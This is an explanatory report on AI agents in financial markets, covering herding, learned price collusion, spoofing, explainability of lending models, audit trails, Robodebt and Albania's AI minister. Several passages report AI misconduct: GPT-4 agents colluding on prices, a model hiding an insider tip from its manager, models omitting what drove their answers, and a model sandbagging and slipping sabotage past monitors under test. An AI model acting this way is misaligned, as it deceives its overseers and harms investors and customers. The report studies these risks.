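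Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, found that LLM agents varied less in strategy than people do, yet didn't reliably produce the large bubbles that people do in the same experiment. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study, with markets made up of 20 copies of one model. The traders had enough information to calculate the asset's true value. If everyone correctly values a share at £28, the price stays near £28 and trading alike does no harm. Real shares have no such known value, and a shared error could push the price far from what they are worth. A later study, *Machine Spirits* (2026), warns that LLM markets can behave in many different ways and that it is hard to know whether a bubble will form.

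### Why the experiments disagree

The ECB and Federal Reserve experiments gave agents different reasons to follow others. In the fund, every redemption hurts those who stay, while an agent that leaves gets 1 no matter how many others leave. In the trading experiment, each sale lowers the price, so the next trader has less reason to sell. The fund resembles a bank, where agents might withdraw deposits together, and the trading experiment resembles an ordinary day on an exchange. An LLM that follows its own hint on an exchange might still join a run on a fund.

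The Q-learning agents also had half a million rounds to learn the same lesson from losses, while the LLMs in both experiments learned nothing from past defaults. An LLM agent that kept a record of its trades and changed its strategy after losses might behave more like the Q-learning agents.

None of these experiments reproduces a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the important question is whether agents rely more on the crowd under stress, and notes that no experiment has yet tested this. Most of the LLMs used in the experiments are also old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that models' biases change with size and generation. The models' answers became more human-like in tasks about preferences, while large advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

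In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study how LLMs respond to information and limits, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which LLM agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. According to a BIS poster, the project will also look for amplification under stress and test ways to change the agents' behaviour. At the end of August, BIS still listed the project as ongoing, with no results posted.

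### Whether better models would disagree more

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI could make reactions to news more varied, because LLMs rely more on their own information than people do. A capable agent could also fit its trades more closely to its owner's needs. After the same news, it may be right to sell for an owner who is saving for a house and do nothing for one who is saving for retirement.

This could lower the correlation a lot without removing the problem. Suppose each agent's order has one part that depends on its owner and another that all agents share because they use the same model. If the owner's part is typically three times as large as the shared part, the correlation is 0.1, and the combined order of 100 agents typically swings by about 33 times one agent's typical order. In a crisis, the owners' plans may stay the same while the agents' shared reaction to news grows. If the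 shared part becomes three times as large as the owner's part, the correlation rises to 0.9 and the swing to about 95 times one agent's typical order, which will also be larger.

Better models might also become more alike as they make fewer mistakes. That would be welcome where they reach the same correct answer, but it wouldn't prevent forced selling. Two excellent agents that both borrowed to buy the same underpriced shares may have to sell them on the same day.

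### What trading data could settle

Nobody can yet measure how similar AI agents are across real markets, because public data rarely show who uses which model. Researchers have had to rely on indirect signs. Huang and You (2026) used biographies to identify US mutual fund managers with AI skills. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) uses hedge funds' portfolio decisions to estimate how much they rely on generative AI. Neither method can show whether two funds sold at the same time because they used the same model. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that traders use and how firms train them.

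To find out whether AI agents trade alike, regulators would need time-stamped orders and a record of which accounts each agent controls, along with its model, version, supplier and news feed. They could then compare agents on the same model with agents on different models that serve similar customers. A better test would be to track orders when a supplier replaces a model overnight. If its users' orders shift together while other traders carry on as before, the new model is probably the cause. The data would have to include market crises, since agents that trade differently in calm markets may still sell together in a crisis.

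Comparing accounts two at a time could miss the danger of agents trading alike. Suppose Robinhood's roughly 150,000 agent accounts each typically traded one unit, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two accounts. That correlation would be hard to notice in a single pair, but the combined orders would typically swing by about 15,000 units, compared with 387 if the accounts were unrelated. A regulator could see the difference by adding up all the orders from one model.

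## Whether learning algorithms collude or manipulate prices

Agents that learn from their profits may do harm by finding out that they all earn more when none of them competes hard. Economists call this tacit collusion, which means keeping prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. For example, two petrol stations on the same road may both avoid cutting prices because each owner knows the other would match a cut within the hour. Researchers disagree about whether programs would learn to do the same in real markets without being told to.

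### When collusion lasts

Suppose two firms each earn 10 a period when they compete and 15 when both keep their prices high. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns 22 for one period. The other firm then competes in every later period, so both earn 10. Undercutting therefore gains the first firm 7 once and loses it 5 in every later period.

Let δ be how much the next period's profit counts compared with this period's. The later losses are then worth 5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ and so on, which adds up to 5δ/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if

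5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, which means δ ≥ 7/12

If δ is 0.5, the later losses are worth only 5 and the firm cheats. If δ is 0.9, they are worth 45 and it doesn't.

A firm gives the future less weight if it is impatient or expects the market to change soon. This is seldom an obstacle to collusion among fast traders, whose next period may be a second away. They have more trouble noticing that somebody has cheated, because orders on an exchange are usually anonymous, while a petrol station shows its prices on a sign. If rivals take k periods to notice, and the cheater earns 22 in each of them, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 7/12. With δ at 0.9, the threat works only if they notice within five periods.

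### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs can find such a strategy by themselves in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, as in the simulated fund where AI investors chose whether to redeem, but here the scores also depended on the prices both firms charged in the last round and took account of future profits. After each round, the score of the chosen price moves part of the way towards

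profit this round + δ × best score available next round

In the example with δ at 0.9, high prices forever are worth 150 and low prices forever are worth 100. If the rival responds to any price cut by charging low prices forever, undercutting is worth 22 + 0.9 × 100 = 112. A program that currently scores undercutting at 130, and moves that score a tenth of the way toward 112 with each update, lowers it to 128.2. After enough of these updates, the program stops undercutting, even though the formula has no term for the rival and nobody has told the program to cooperate.

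In the main experiment, two programs sold similar products and chose among 15 prices. The researchers measured the profit gain, which is 0% if the programs earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn as much as a single monopolist would. The programs typically reached 70% to 90%. In the example above, a gain of 85% would mean earning 14.25 a period.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round after training. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. This brief punishment made the first program's cut unprofitable in nearly every case.

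### Informed traders who hold back

On an exchange, traders can collude by trading less. Suppose a company's shares cost £10, and two AI traders learn that the shares are worth £11. Each share the traders buy raises the price by 0.1p, and both pay the final price.

| What the traders do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 each | £10.67 | £111 each |
| Both hold back | 250 each | £10.50 | £125 each |
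| One cheats | 375 and 250 | £10.63 | £141 and £94 |

The price moves two-thirds of the way to the true value when the traders compete but only halfway when they hold back, so whoever sells to them gets less for the shares.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) studied a richer version of this situation in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their algorithmic traders used Q-learning and could not communicate. Ordinary investors, who didn't know the true value, also placed orders. The algorithms learned to react too weakly to what they knew, and earned more than they would have under competition. This happened in two ways, depending on the market.

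Traders can collude through a price-trigger strategy. Each trader holds back until the price moves further than it would if the other were also holding back, then trades aggressively for a while as punishment. In the example, each trader would infer that the other had cheated if the price were £10.63 instead of £10.50. Cheating gains about £16 once and costs about £14 in each later round, so the threat of punishment deters it if the discount factor δ is at least 0.53.

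But ordinary investors' orders also move the price, and if they often move it by 60p, nobody can pick out the extra 12p caused by cheating. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), collusion through threats arises only when price efficiency and information asymmetry are not too high. In a very efficient market, informed traders can profit only if the market maker can't easily distinguish their orders from everyone else's, which also hides those orders from other traders.

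The other route, over-pruning bias, involves no threats. It resembles the hot stove effect in the simulated fund, where agents stopped trying an option after a run of losses. Suppose other people's orders raise or lower the price by 60p with equal chance, and one trading program always buys 250 shares. A second program earns £141 on average if it buys 375 shares and £125 if it buys 250. In a bad round, it loses £84 on the larger order and only £25 on the smaller one. A few bad rounds can push its score for large orders below its score for small ones. It then stops placing large orders, so the low score is never corrected. A lucky streak does less lasting damage, because the program keeps placing large orders and soon corrects the score. When every program learns this way, they all end up trading too little.

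In both cases prices reflect less of what the traders know. Liquidity also falls, because a market maker who expects informed traders to hold back treats each share they buy as a sign of bigger news and raises the price more. In Albert Kyle's (1985) model, on which Dou and colleagues built theirs, two informed traders who act as one increase each order's effect on the price by about 6%. Ordinary investors pay for this too, because the market maker can't tell their orders from those of informed traders.

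Price-trigger collusion and over-pruning would call for different remedies. Price-trigger collusion might weaken if exchanges made it harder to infer what others had traded, though that could make prices less useful to everyone else. Over-pruning persists even in efficient markets, but a single firm could escape it if its agent tried large orders often enough to learn that they earn £16 more on average. Rivals with the same bias wouldn't punish the firm for this. Whether firms would discover the gain depends on how much they are willing to lose on experiments.

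### Market makers and large sellers

Market makers can collude by keeping the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes an experiment by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers using deep reinforcement learning settled on wider gaps than competition would produce. The same behavior on a real exchange could undo some of the savings that automated quotes brought investors after 2003.

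The exchange's rules may also affect how easily market makers collude. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) cites another experiment in which the result depended on the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change. A market maker that undercuts a 3p gap has to give up at least 1p if the tick is 1p, but only 0.1p if the tick is 0.1p.

Large sellers face a similar choice. If two funds want to sell the same shares by the end of the day, each would like to sell before the other lowers the price, but if both rush, they both get less. Lillo and Macrì had two deep-learning programs play this game repeatedly. The programs' selling costs were lower than in the competitive outcome, and often close to those they would have had by cooperating. This could benefit pension savers whose funds are selling, but whoever buys the shares pays more.

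Lillo and Macrì's result left open whether the programs were punishing one another. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) reports that programs do punish one another in the same kind of game. When one program departed from the selling pattern they had learned, the other's response hurt the first. The paper also cites Koulouris and Campajola, who found that programs reached collusive results more often, and kept them longer, if they could remember earlier prices and their own earlier trades.

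### Petrol stations and language models

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often and responding to rivals faster.

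Margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that seemed to have adopted the software and had competitors nearby. They didn't rise at stations without local competitors, so better demand prediction alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Where exactly two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs had to learn.

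This is strong evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but weaker evidence of how it does so. The researchers couldn't inspect the programs, and they may have misidentified some stations. Stations that bought from the same supplier might also have received similar advice. The result doesn't automatically apply to shares, because a driver compares a few local stations while a share can attract buyers from all over the world.

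Language models seem to need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 agents a pricing game similar to Calvano's. They instructed each agent to seek long-run profit and gave it the record of recent prices and profits, along with its own notes from earlier rounds. Within 300 rounds, pairs of agents charged well above the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude.

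Small changes in the instructions greatly affected prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war, and the researchers found that this concern contributed to the high prices. An owner could therefore cause collusion with an instruction that looks harmless.

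The vending contests of 2026 suggest that models newer than GPT-4 still tend to collude. The agents in those contests could message one another and openly proposed minimum prices, so their conduct was closer to an ordinary cartel than to tacit collusion. Several also broke the agreements, which shows that colluding agents still have to deal with cheating.

### How well the objections hold up

A common but weak objection is that the programs learn too slowly. Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price a day. A trading agent that made a decision every second, day and night, would finish that many in about ten days, and a firm can also train its agent in a simulation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested newer methods based on neural networks and found that they learned to collude faster than Q-learning,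 though only in some runs. The GPT-4 results also weaken the objection. However, ten days is still a long time in a financial market, and an agent's rivals may change their strategies before it has finished learning.

The objection that the experiments are too simple is harder to dismiss. Most involve two or three firms, a short list of prices and customers whose behaviour never changes. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) notes that collusion by reinforcement learning typically needs extensive training and the ability to learn complicated strategies based on past events.

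However, the same paper finds that much simpler programs can also end up with high prices, even if they ignore their rivals. Suppose a seller loses 10 customers for each £1 it adds to its price and gains five for each £1 its rival adds. If both raise their prices by £1 at the same time, the seller loses only five customers, so a program that ignores the rival underestimates how many customers its own price increases lose. If each seller would have 100 customers when both prices are zero, and neither has any costs, competition leads to a price of £6.67. But if their prices always moved together while the programs were learning, both programs would choose £10, the price a monopolist would charge. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) also studies programs that know nothing about competitors, without assuming that the link between sellers' prices becomes stable.

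Programs like these can't punish a rival, because they don't track its prices. Some economists define collusion as a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes those that don't, so they would say these programs aren't colluding. Over-pruning wouldn't count as collusion under that definition either, though customers and investors would still lose money.

Even where programs punish, the threat of punishment may not be the reason prices stay high. Lillo and Macrì cite an analysis which found that high prices and punishment both result from how the programs learn, and that neither causes the other. The programs experiment at the same time and then change their behavior too slowly. If that is right, a rule that prevented punishment might not lower prices.

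Whether pricing programs collude also depends on the algorithm. Some fairly simple learning methods provably end up at the competitive price if every firm uses them, and *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) proves that certain algorithms will not learn to collude. In another case, collusion can disappear when researchers change how fast the programs learn. Collusion is therefore not inevitable when programs set prices, but firms choose their own algorithms, and a firm that tries several will probably keep whichever earns the most. Most of these experiments and proofs also assume that every firm uses the same kind of algorithm, so they are weak evidence about markets where firms use different ones.

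High profits should also attract new rivals. If a third trader joins the two who were limiting themselves to 250 shares each, its most profitable choice is to buy 250 too. The price then rises to £10.75 and each trader earns £63, the same as three competing traders would earn. To go on colluding, all three would have to trade less. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion was harder with more firms but not impossible, with the profit gain falling to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. An exchange with dozens of skilled traders should be less prone to collusion than a road with two petrol stations, but a few firms do much of the fast trading, and six won most of the races in London.

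### Programs that learn to manipulate

A single agent can also learn to mislead other traders. In the order book for the invented company, selling 500 shares at once brought in £4,985. Suppose an agent first bids £9.98 each for 5,000 shares, far more than anyone else wants to buy. Other traders take this as a sign of strong demand and raise their own bids to £10.03. The agent sells them its 500 shares for £5,015 and cancels the large bid. It has earned £30 more, so reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat this.

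Spoofing, the offence for which US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, means placing large orders and cancelling them before they trade, to move the price. In 2020 the researcher Takanobu Mizuta let a program evolve its trading in a simulated market without telling it what manipulation was. The program found that manipulating the price was the most profitable way to trade. The other traders in the simulation followed fixed rules, whereas real traders would eventually learn to distrust large bids that vanish, so the strategy might become less profitable.

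Agents may also be able to exploit bubbles. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, Dou and colleagues found in 2026 that learning traders with imprecise information sometimes fail to coordinate, which keeps prices steady, and sometimes learn to ride a bubble together, which makes it worse. In a related study the same year, Dou let the traders plan ahead, and they learned to create bubbles and profit from them when many other investors were buying simply because prices had risen. This is worrying because developers are trying to make agents better at planning.

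Officials have begun to take these risks seriously. In 2024, Jonathan Hall warned that a trading program told only to maximise profit might collude (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Five days later, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr also named collusion and market manipulation among the risks that need guarding against (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). The evidence that trading algorithms might collude or manipulate prices still comes mostly from simulations.

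### What the law looks for

Competition law mostly punishes agreements. The main US statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and European and British law prohibit agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. In 2015 a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to fixing prices using software, but he had first agreed on the plan with other sellers. If two owners separately tell their pricing algorithms to make money, and both algorithms learn to keep prices high, the owners have made no agreement and there may be no offence to prosecute.

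Manipulation law often depends on intent. Under US law, spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Sarao had asked a programmer for software to help him place such orders, which gave prosecutors evidence of his intent. But the owner of a learning agent may have asked it only to make a profit. Aldridge and Krawciw conclude that neither fixed compliance rules nor a review of intent can detect harmful coordination that nobody asked for.

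The gap is narrower in the European Union and the UK, where the civil rules on market abuse cover orders likely to give a false or misleading signal, even if nobody can prove what the trader intended. These rules would probably cover the fake bid for 5,000 shares, but they would do little about the two traders who bought 250 shares instead of 333, because both placed genuine orders and no law requires a trader to buy more.

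Lawmakers could make owners responsible for collusion that their agents learn, but regulators would need a way to detect it. They could repeat Calvano's test by making one agent trade more aggressively in a simulation and checking whether the others punish it. The test would detect price-trigger strategies but miss collusion through over-pruning, where the other agents don't react. An owner who saw agents punish each other in the test and used them anyway would find it harder to claim ignorance.

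Legal 500 reports that the head of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that it would make full use of existing laws, including the Enterprise Act 2002, before asking for new powers. The Act may suit learned collusion better than the ban on agreements, because it allows the competition authority to investigate a market that works badly, and to order changes, without proving that anyone broke the law. The authority would still have to show that competition was weaker than it should be. That is easy in the example, because everyone can see that the shares are worth £11, but on a real exchange nobody knows the true value, and it is hard to tell a cautious trader from a colluding one.

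## Whether AI decisions about money can be explained and audited

A regulator who can't tell whether a trading agent is cautious or colluding could ask its owner why it bought 250 shares instead of 333, but the owner may not know. Critics of delegation therefore want AI decisions about money to be transparent, and many supporters agree. However, people use "transparent" to mean several things, and a bank can provide one kind of transparency while withholding the others.

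### What people want to know

Suppose a baker applies for a loan of £20,000 and the bank's AI system refuses her.

| Question | An answer in the baker's case | Who most needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI system decide? | Yes, and no person read her application | The customer, and the public when a government agency decides |
| Why did the model give this output? | Her missed payments counted heavily against her | The customer who disputes a decision, and the manager who relies on the model |
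| What did the whole system do, and when? | A time-stamped list of the data, the model version and each step | The supervisor who investigates a failure |
| Who is answerable? | A named manager, who can reverse the refusal | The customer and the public |

Explainability, the degree to which a person can learn why a model gave a particular output, concerns only the second question. The baker wants a reason that applies to her, while the manager wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that a member of this forum, where officials meet outside experts, called the first local explainability and the second global explainability. The two explanations may differ, since missed payments could matter most across 100,000 applicants even if the baker was refused because of her income.

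US law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. If a model has hundreds of inputs, somebody has to work out which ones led to the refusal.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

The baker has a low income and has missed some payments. Her bank's model refuses anyone who scores below 55. An average applicant scores 70 and she scores 30, so the bank wants to know how much of the 40-point gap comes from each input. It can find out by running the model on made-up applicants.

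| Income | Payment record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 70 |
| Hers | Average | 60 |
| Average | Hers | 50 |
| Hers | Hers | 30 |

If the bank changes income first, the score falls by 10, but if it changes income after the payment record, the score falls by 20. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order:

- income: (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 15 points
- payment record: (20 + 30) ÷ 2 = 25 points

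Together they account for all 40 points. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig used it to divide the proceeds in their café model. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or take shortcuts.

Shapley values describe the model's output, not what causes people to repay. If a model has learned that people who apply at 3 a.m. repay less often, an applicant can gain points by waiting until morning without becoming more likely to repay. The baker also can't read directly from the values what she should change. With an average income she would still score 50 and fail, but with an average payment record she would score 60 and pass.

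When inputs are correlated, it is harder to tell which one affected the score. For example, a model might receive an applicant's income and rent but use only rent, subtracting 20 points if the rent is low. Nearly everyone with a low income also pays a low rent. One common version of the method tests the applicant's income with an average rent. It correctly attributes all 20 points to rent, but it relies on combinations of income and rent that rarely occur. Another version fills in the rent that people with the applicant's income usually pay. It attributes 10 points to each input, even though the model never uses income.

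A correct explanation of a lending model can fail to reveal discrimination when one input stands in for another that the lender is not allowed to use. Aldridge and Krawciw, citing a 2016 article by Barocas and Selbst, note that a lender can leave ethnicity out of a model and still disadvantage an ethnic group, because other inputs predict who belongs to it. If postcode is one of those inputs, the explanation "Postcode, 20 points" would be correct but wouldn't reveal the discrimination. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could also hide discrimination on purpose. Their models discriminated on real cases but behaved harmlessly when they detected the made-up cases that explanation methods use.

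### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that banks and courts should stop trying to explain opaque models and use models that people can read. She argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, the bank could use the explanation instead. If explanations are right for 90% of customers, a customer can't tell whether hers is among the 10% that are wrong.

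The baker's bank could write its model as a scorecard:

- Start with 70 points.
- Subtract 10 for a low income.
- Subtract 20 for missed payments.
- Subtract another 10 if both apply.

She could work out her 30 points herself, and would notice if the bank had somebody else's missed payments on her file.

The usual argument against simple models is that they are less accurate, and that even a small loss of accuracy is expensive. If a bank makes 100,000 loans and a complex model cuts defaults from 3% to 2.8%, the bank avoids 200 defaults and, at £5,000 each, saves £1m. Customers may also gain if the complex model identifies reliable borrowers whom the bank would refuse if it used a scorecard.

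Rudin answers that readable and opaque models usually differ little or not at all in accuracy when the data are in a neat table with meaningful columns, as a bank's often are. In a 2018 competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO, her team's readable model was about as accurate as the opaque ones they tried. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a 2022 study of US mortgages by Fuster and colleagues, in which machine learning found patterns that a traditional model missed, but also widened the differences in credit outcomes between and within ethnic groups. The study doesn't refute Rudin, because the traditional model wasn't necessarily the best readable one.

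For loans, it seems reasonable to expect a bank to try a good scorecard first and show what a complex model adds. Rudin's advice is much harder to follow for an agent that reads the news, because nobody knows how to write a short scorecard for a page of text.

### What an agent writes about its reasons

An LLM agent can at least describe its reasons in words. Many models write a chain of thought, or working text, before they answer or act, and a person or another program can check it. In Apollo Research's insider trading test, GPT-4 mentioned an illegal tip in its private reasoning but left it out of its report to the manager, so anyone who read both would have noticed the omission.

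Written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A shopping agent could mislead its owner in the same way. The agents in Microsoft's simulated market strongly favoured the first offer they received, and such an agent could give a sensible explanation based on price and quality without mentioning which offer came first.

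Newer models may be harder to check. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers helped write a paper that described readable reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" safeguard, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got certain kinds of sabotage past OpenAI's monitors.

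Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing. In the company's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The results don't show that an Astra agent managing somebody's savings would hide its reasons, but they do mean that a bank can't treat an innocent-looking chain of thought as proof that nothing was wrong with the decision. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and called for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

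Competition could make AI reasoning even harder to read. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes the model's internal numbers through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its work without writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all.

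A firm can test an AI agent's stated reason for a decision by running the decision again with one thing changed. Say an agent sells a company's shares after reading 20 news items, and writes that it sold because profits were weak. The firm repeats the decision 100 times with all 20 items, and 100 times without one of them, a headline alleging fraud. If the agent sells 90 times with the headline and 15 times without it, the headline had a large effect, even though the agent didn't mention it. The test works only if the firm has kept the news items and the instructions, and can still run the same version of the model.

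### Judging a model by its results

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings in late 2025 with firms including banks and insurers. Several participants thought that the traditional way of explaining a model, tracing how inputs lead to outputs, was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system may do.

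These firms have a stake in this, because proving how a model works takes time and money. Still, the Bank of England seems to lean the same way. In its response to a parliamentary inquiry, it described its regulation of AI as focused on outcomes and cited the roundtables as evidence that the industry welcomed this.

Testing a model's results works even when a bank bought the model from a supplier and can't inspect it. It can also reveal what an explanation misses. For example, if a lender refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% of equally reliable applicants from another, a supervisor can see the problem even though the model has no input for ethnicity.

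The baker, however, no longer gets a reason for her bank's decision. The bank may be able to show that 97% of its decisions are correct, but she still can't tell whether hers is among the other 3%, or what to dispute.

Testing also tends to miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 decisions, a test of 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of missing it. The bank would need to test about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A trading agent's worst fault may appear only in a crash, and firms have too few crashes to test it on. Even common faults can take years to show up, as when a bank lends to the wrong people.

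The model may also change after the test. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund whose trading model retrains every month and depends on a supplier's language model. When the supplier upgrades its model, the fund may start to trade differently, although no part of the system is broken and no alarm goes off. They propose an alarm that tracks how a strategy's decisions vary with its costs. It doesn't require access to the model's internal values, but so far they have demonstrated it only on synthetic data. Many firms may not be ready to run such checks, since they found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclose using AI report a formal policy for governing it.

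One member of the AI Consortium doubted that monitoring outputs would be enough, and suggested that firms may also have to monitor a system's separate components in real time as errors become harder to detect. Firms would then still depend partly on looking inside the system, which the roundtable participants wanted to rely on less.

### Records of every order

Exchanges and their regulators have long relied on audit trails, time-stamped records from which they can reconstruct a trade. After the flash crash of 2010, US investigators had to piece together data from many sources. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build a Consolidated Audit Trail, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It records each order for US-listed shares and options from when it reaches a broker until it is cancelled or filled, and links the order to a customer, so a regulator can follow one trader across many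 exchanges. But the trail leaves out futures, so it wouldn't have recorded Waddell & Reed's sale of E-mini contracts.

European rules give regulators more information about the programs. Since 2018, trading firms have had to flag orders that come from algorithms and give each algorithm an identifier, so regulators can see which person or program chose a trade and which carried it out. High-frequency firms must also keep their clocks within 100 millionths of a second of official time. That is precise enough for most investigations, but not for working out who was first in a typical London speed race.

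The agent that placed a fake bid for 5,000 shares in the invented company might leave a record like this:

| Time | Algorithm | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02.114 | 27 | Bids £9.98 each for 5,000 shares |
| 10:15:02.390 | 27 | Sells 500 shares at £10.03 each |
| 10:15:02.391 | 27 | Cancels its bid |

This shows an investigator what algorithm 27 did, but not why. The algorithm may have learned that fake bids are profitable, or it may have placed real bids and cancelled them when bad news arrived. If it does the same thing 40 times a week, the innocent explanation becomes hard to believe, but this is still an inference from the pattern.

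An identifier is also less informative when a program learns. Algorithm 27 may keep its number after retraining, even if it trades quite differently. To reconstruct an LLM agent's trade, an investigator would need its orders, its instructions, the news it read and the exact model version. Order records don't contain the other three, so the investigator depends on what the firm and its suppliers have kept.

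### Robodebt and the right to contest a decision

People on benefits can't switch to another welfare office the way a customer can try another bank. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, used a computer to find people who had supposedly been overpaid. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits.

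Suppose a woman earns A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other 16. The computer spreads her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, so it counts A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200, she appears to owe A$400 for each of the 16 fortnights, or A$6,400, when she actually owes nothing.

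The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way. In 2023 a royal commission found that the averaging did not comply with social security law, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

The model had the simplicity Rudin recommends, since its central step was to divide by 26. But that was of little use to the people who received debt letters, because the letters didn't make the averaging clear. People had to disprove the debts with payslips that could be years old. Some won appeals at a tribunal from 2017 onwards, but this changed nothing for anyone else, because the tribunal didn't publish those decisions and the department continued the scheme without challenging the rulings in a higher court.

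According to Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*, the royal commission recommended that agencies tell the public when they automate decisions and explain the process in plain language. Progress has been slow. In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal power to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it.

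Australia has also repeated part of the mistake with people nominally involved. A computer tool that became mandatory in November 2025 decides how much support older people qualify for, using data that human assessors collect. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and got a lower level of support. The assessors could see the error and explain it to them, but couldn't override the tool. By mid-2026 the health department had received 834 requests to review the tool's decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

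The government is now preparing a framework for automated decisions, and the Senate has passed a bill to let assessors override the tool. But in October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume automated welfare penalties (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden computer system.

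### Albania's AI minister

Albania has promised that AI will make public spending more transparent. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister. According to The Express Tribune (2025), it was to manage and award all public contracts with private companies, and to help make tenders "100% free of corruption".

Rama argued that technology has no friends to favour, which matters in a small country where personal connections are common. That is a fair point about bribery at the moment of decision, but a company could still bribe the people who choose the software's data and criteria. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports a warning from Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, that AI might become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse. Rama has also said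 that the government is delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, which is a much smaller role than awarding every contract.

Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud. A decree of 19 September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, according to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*.

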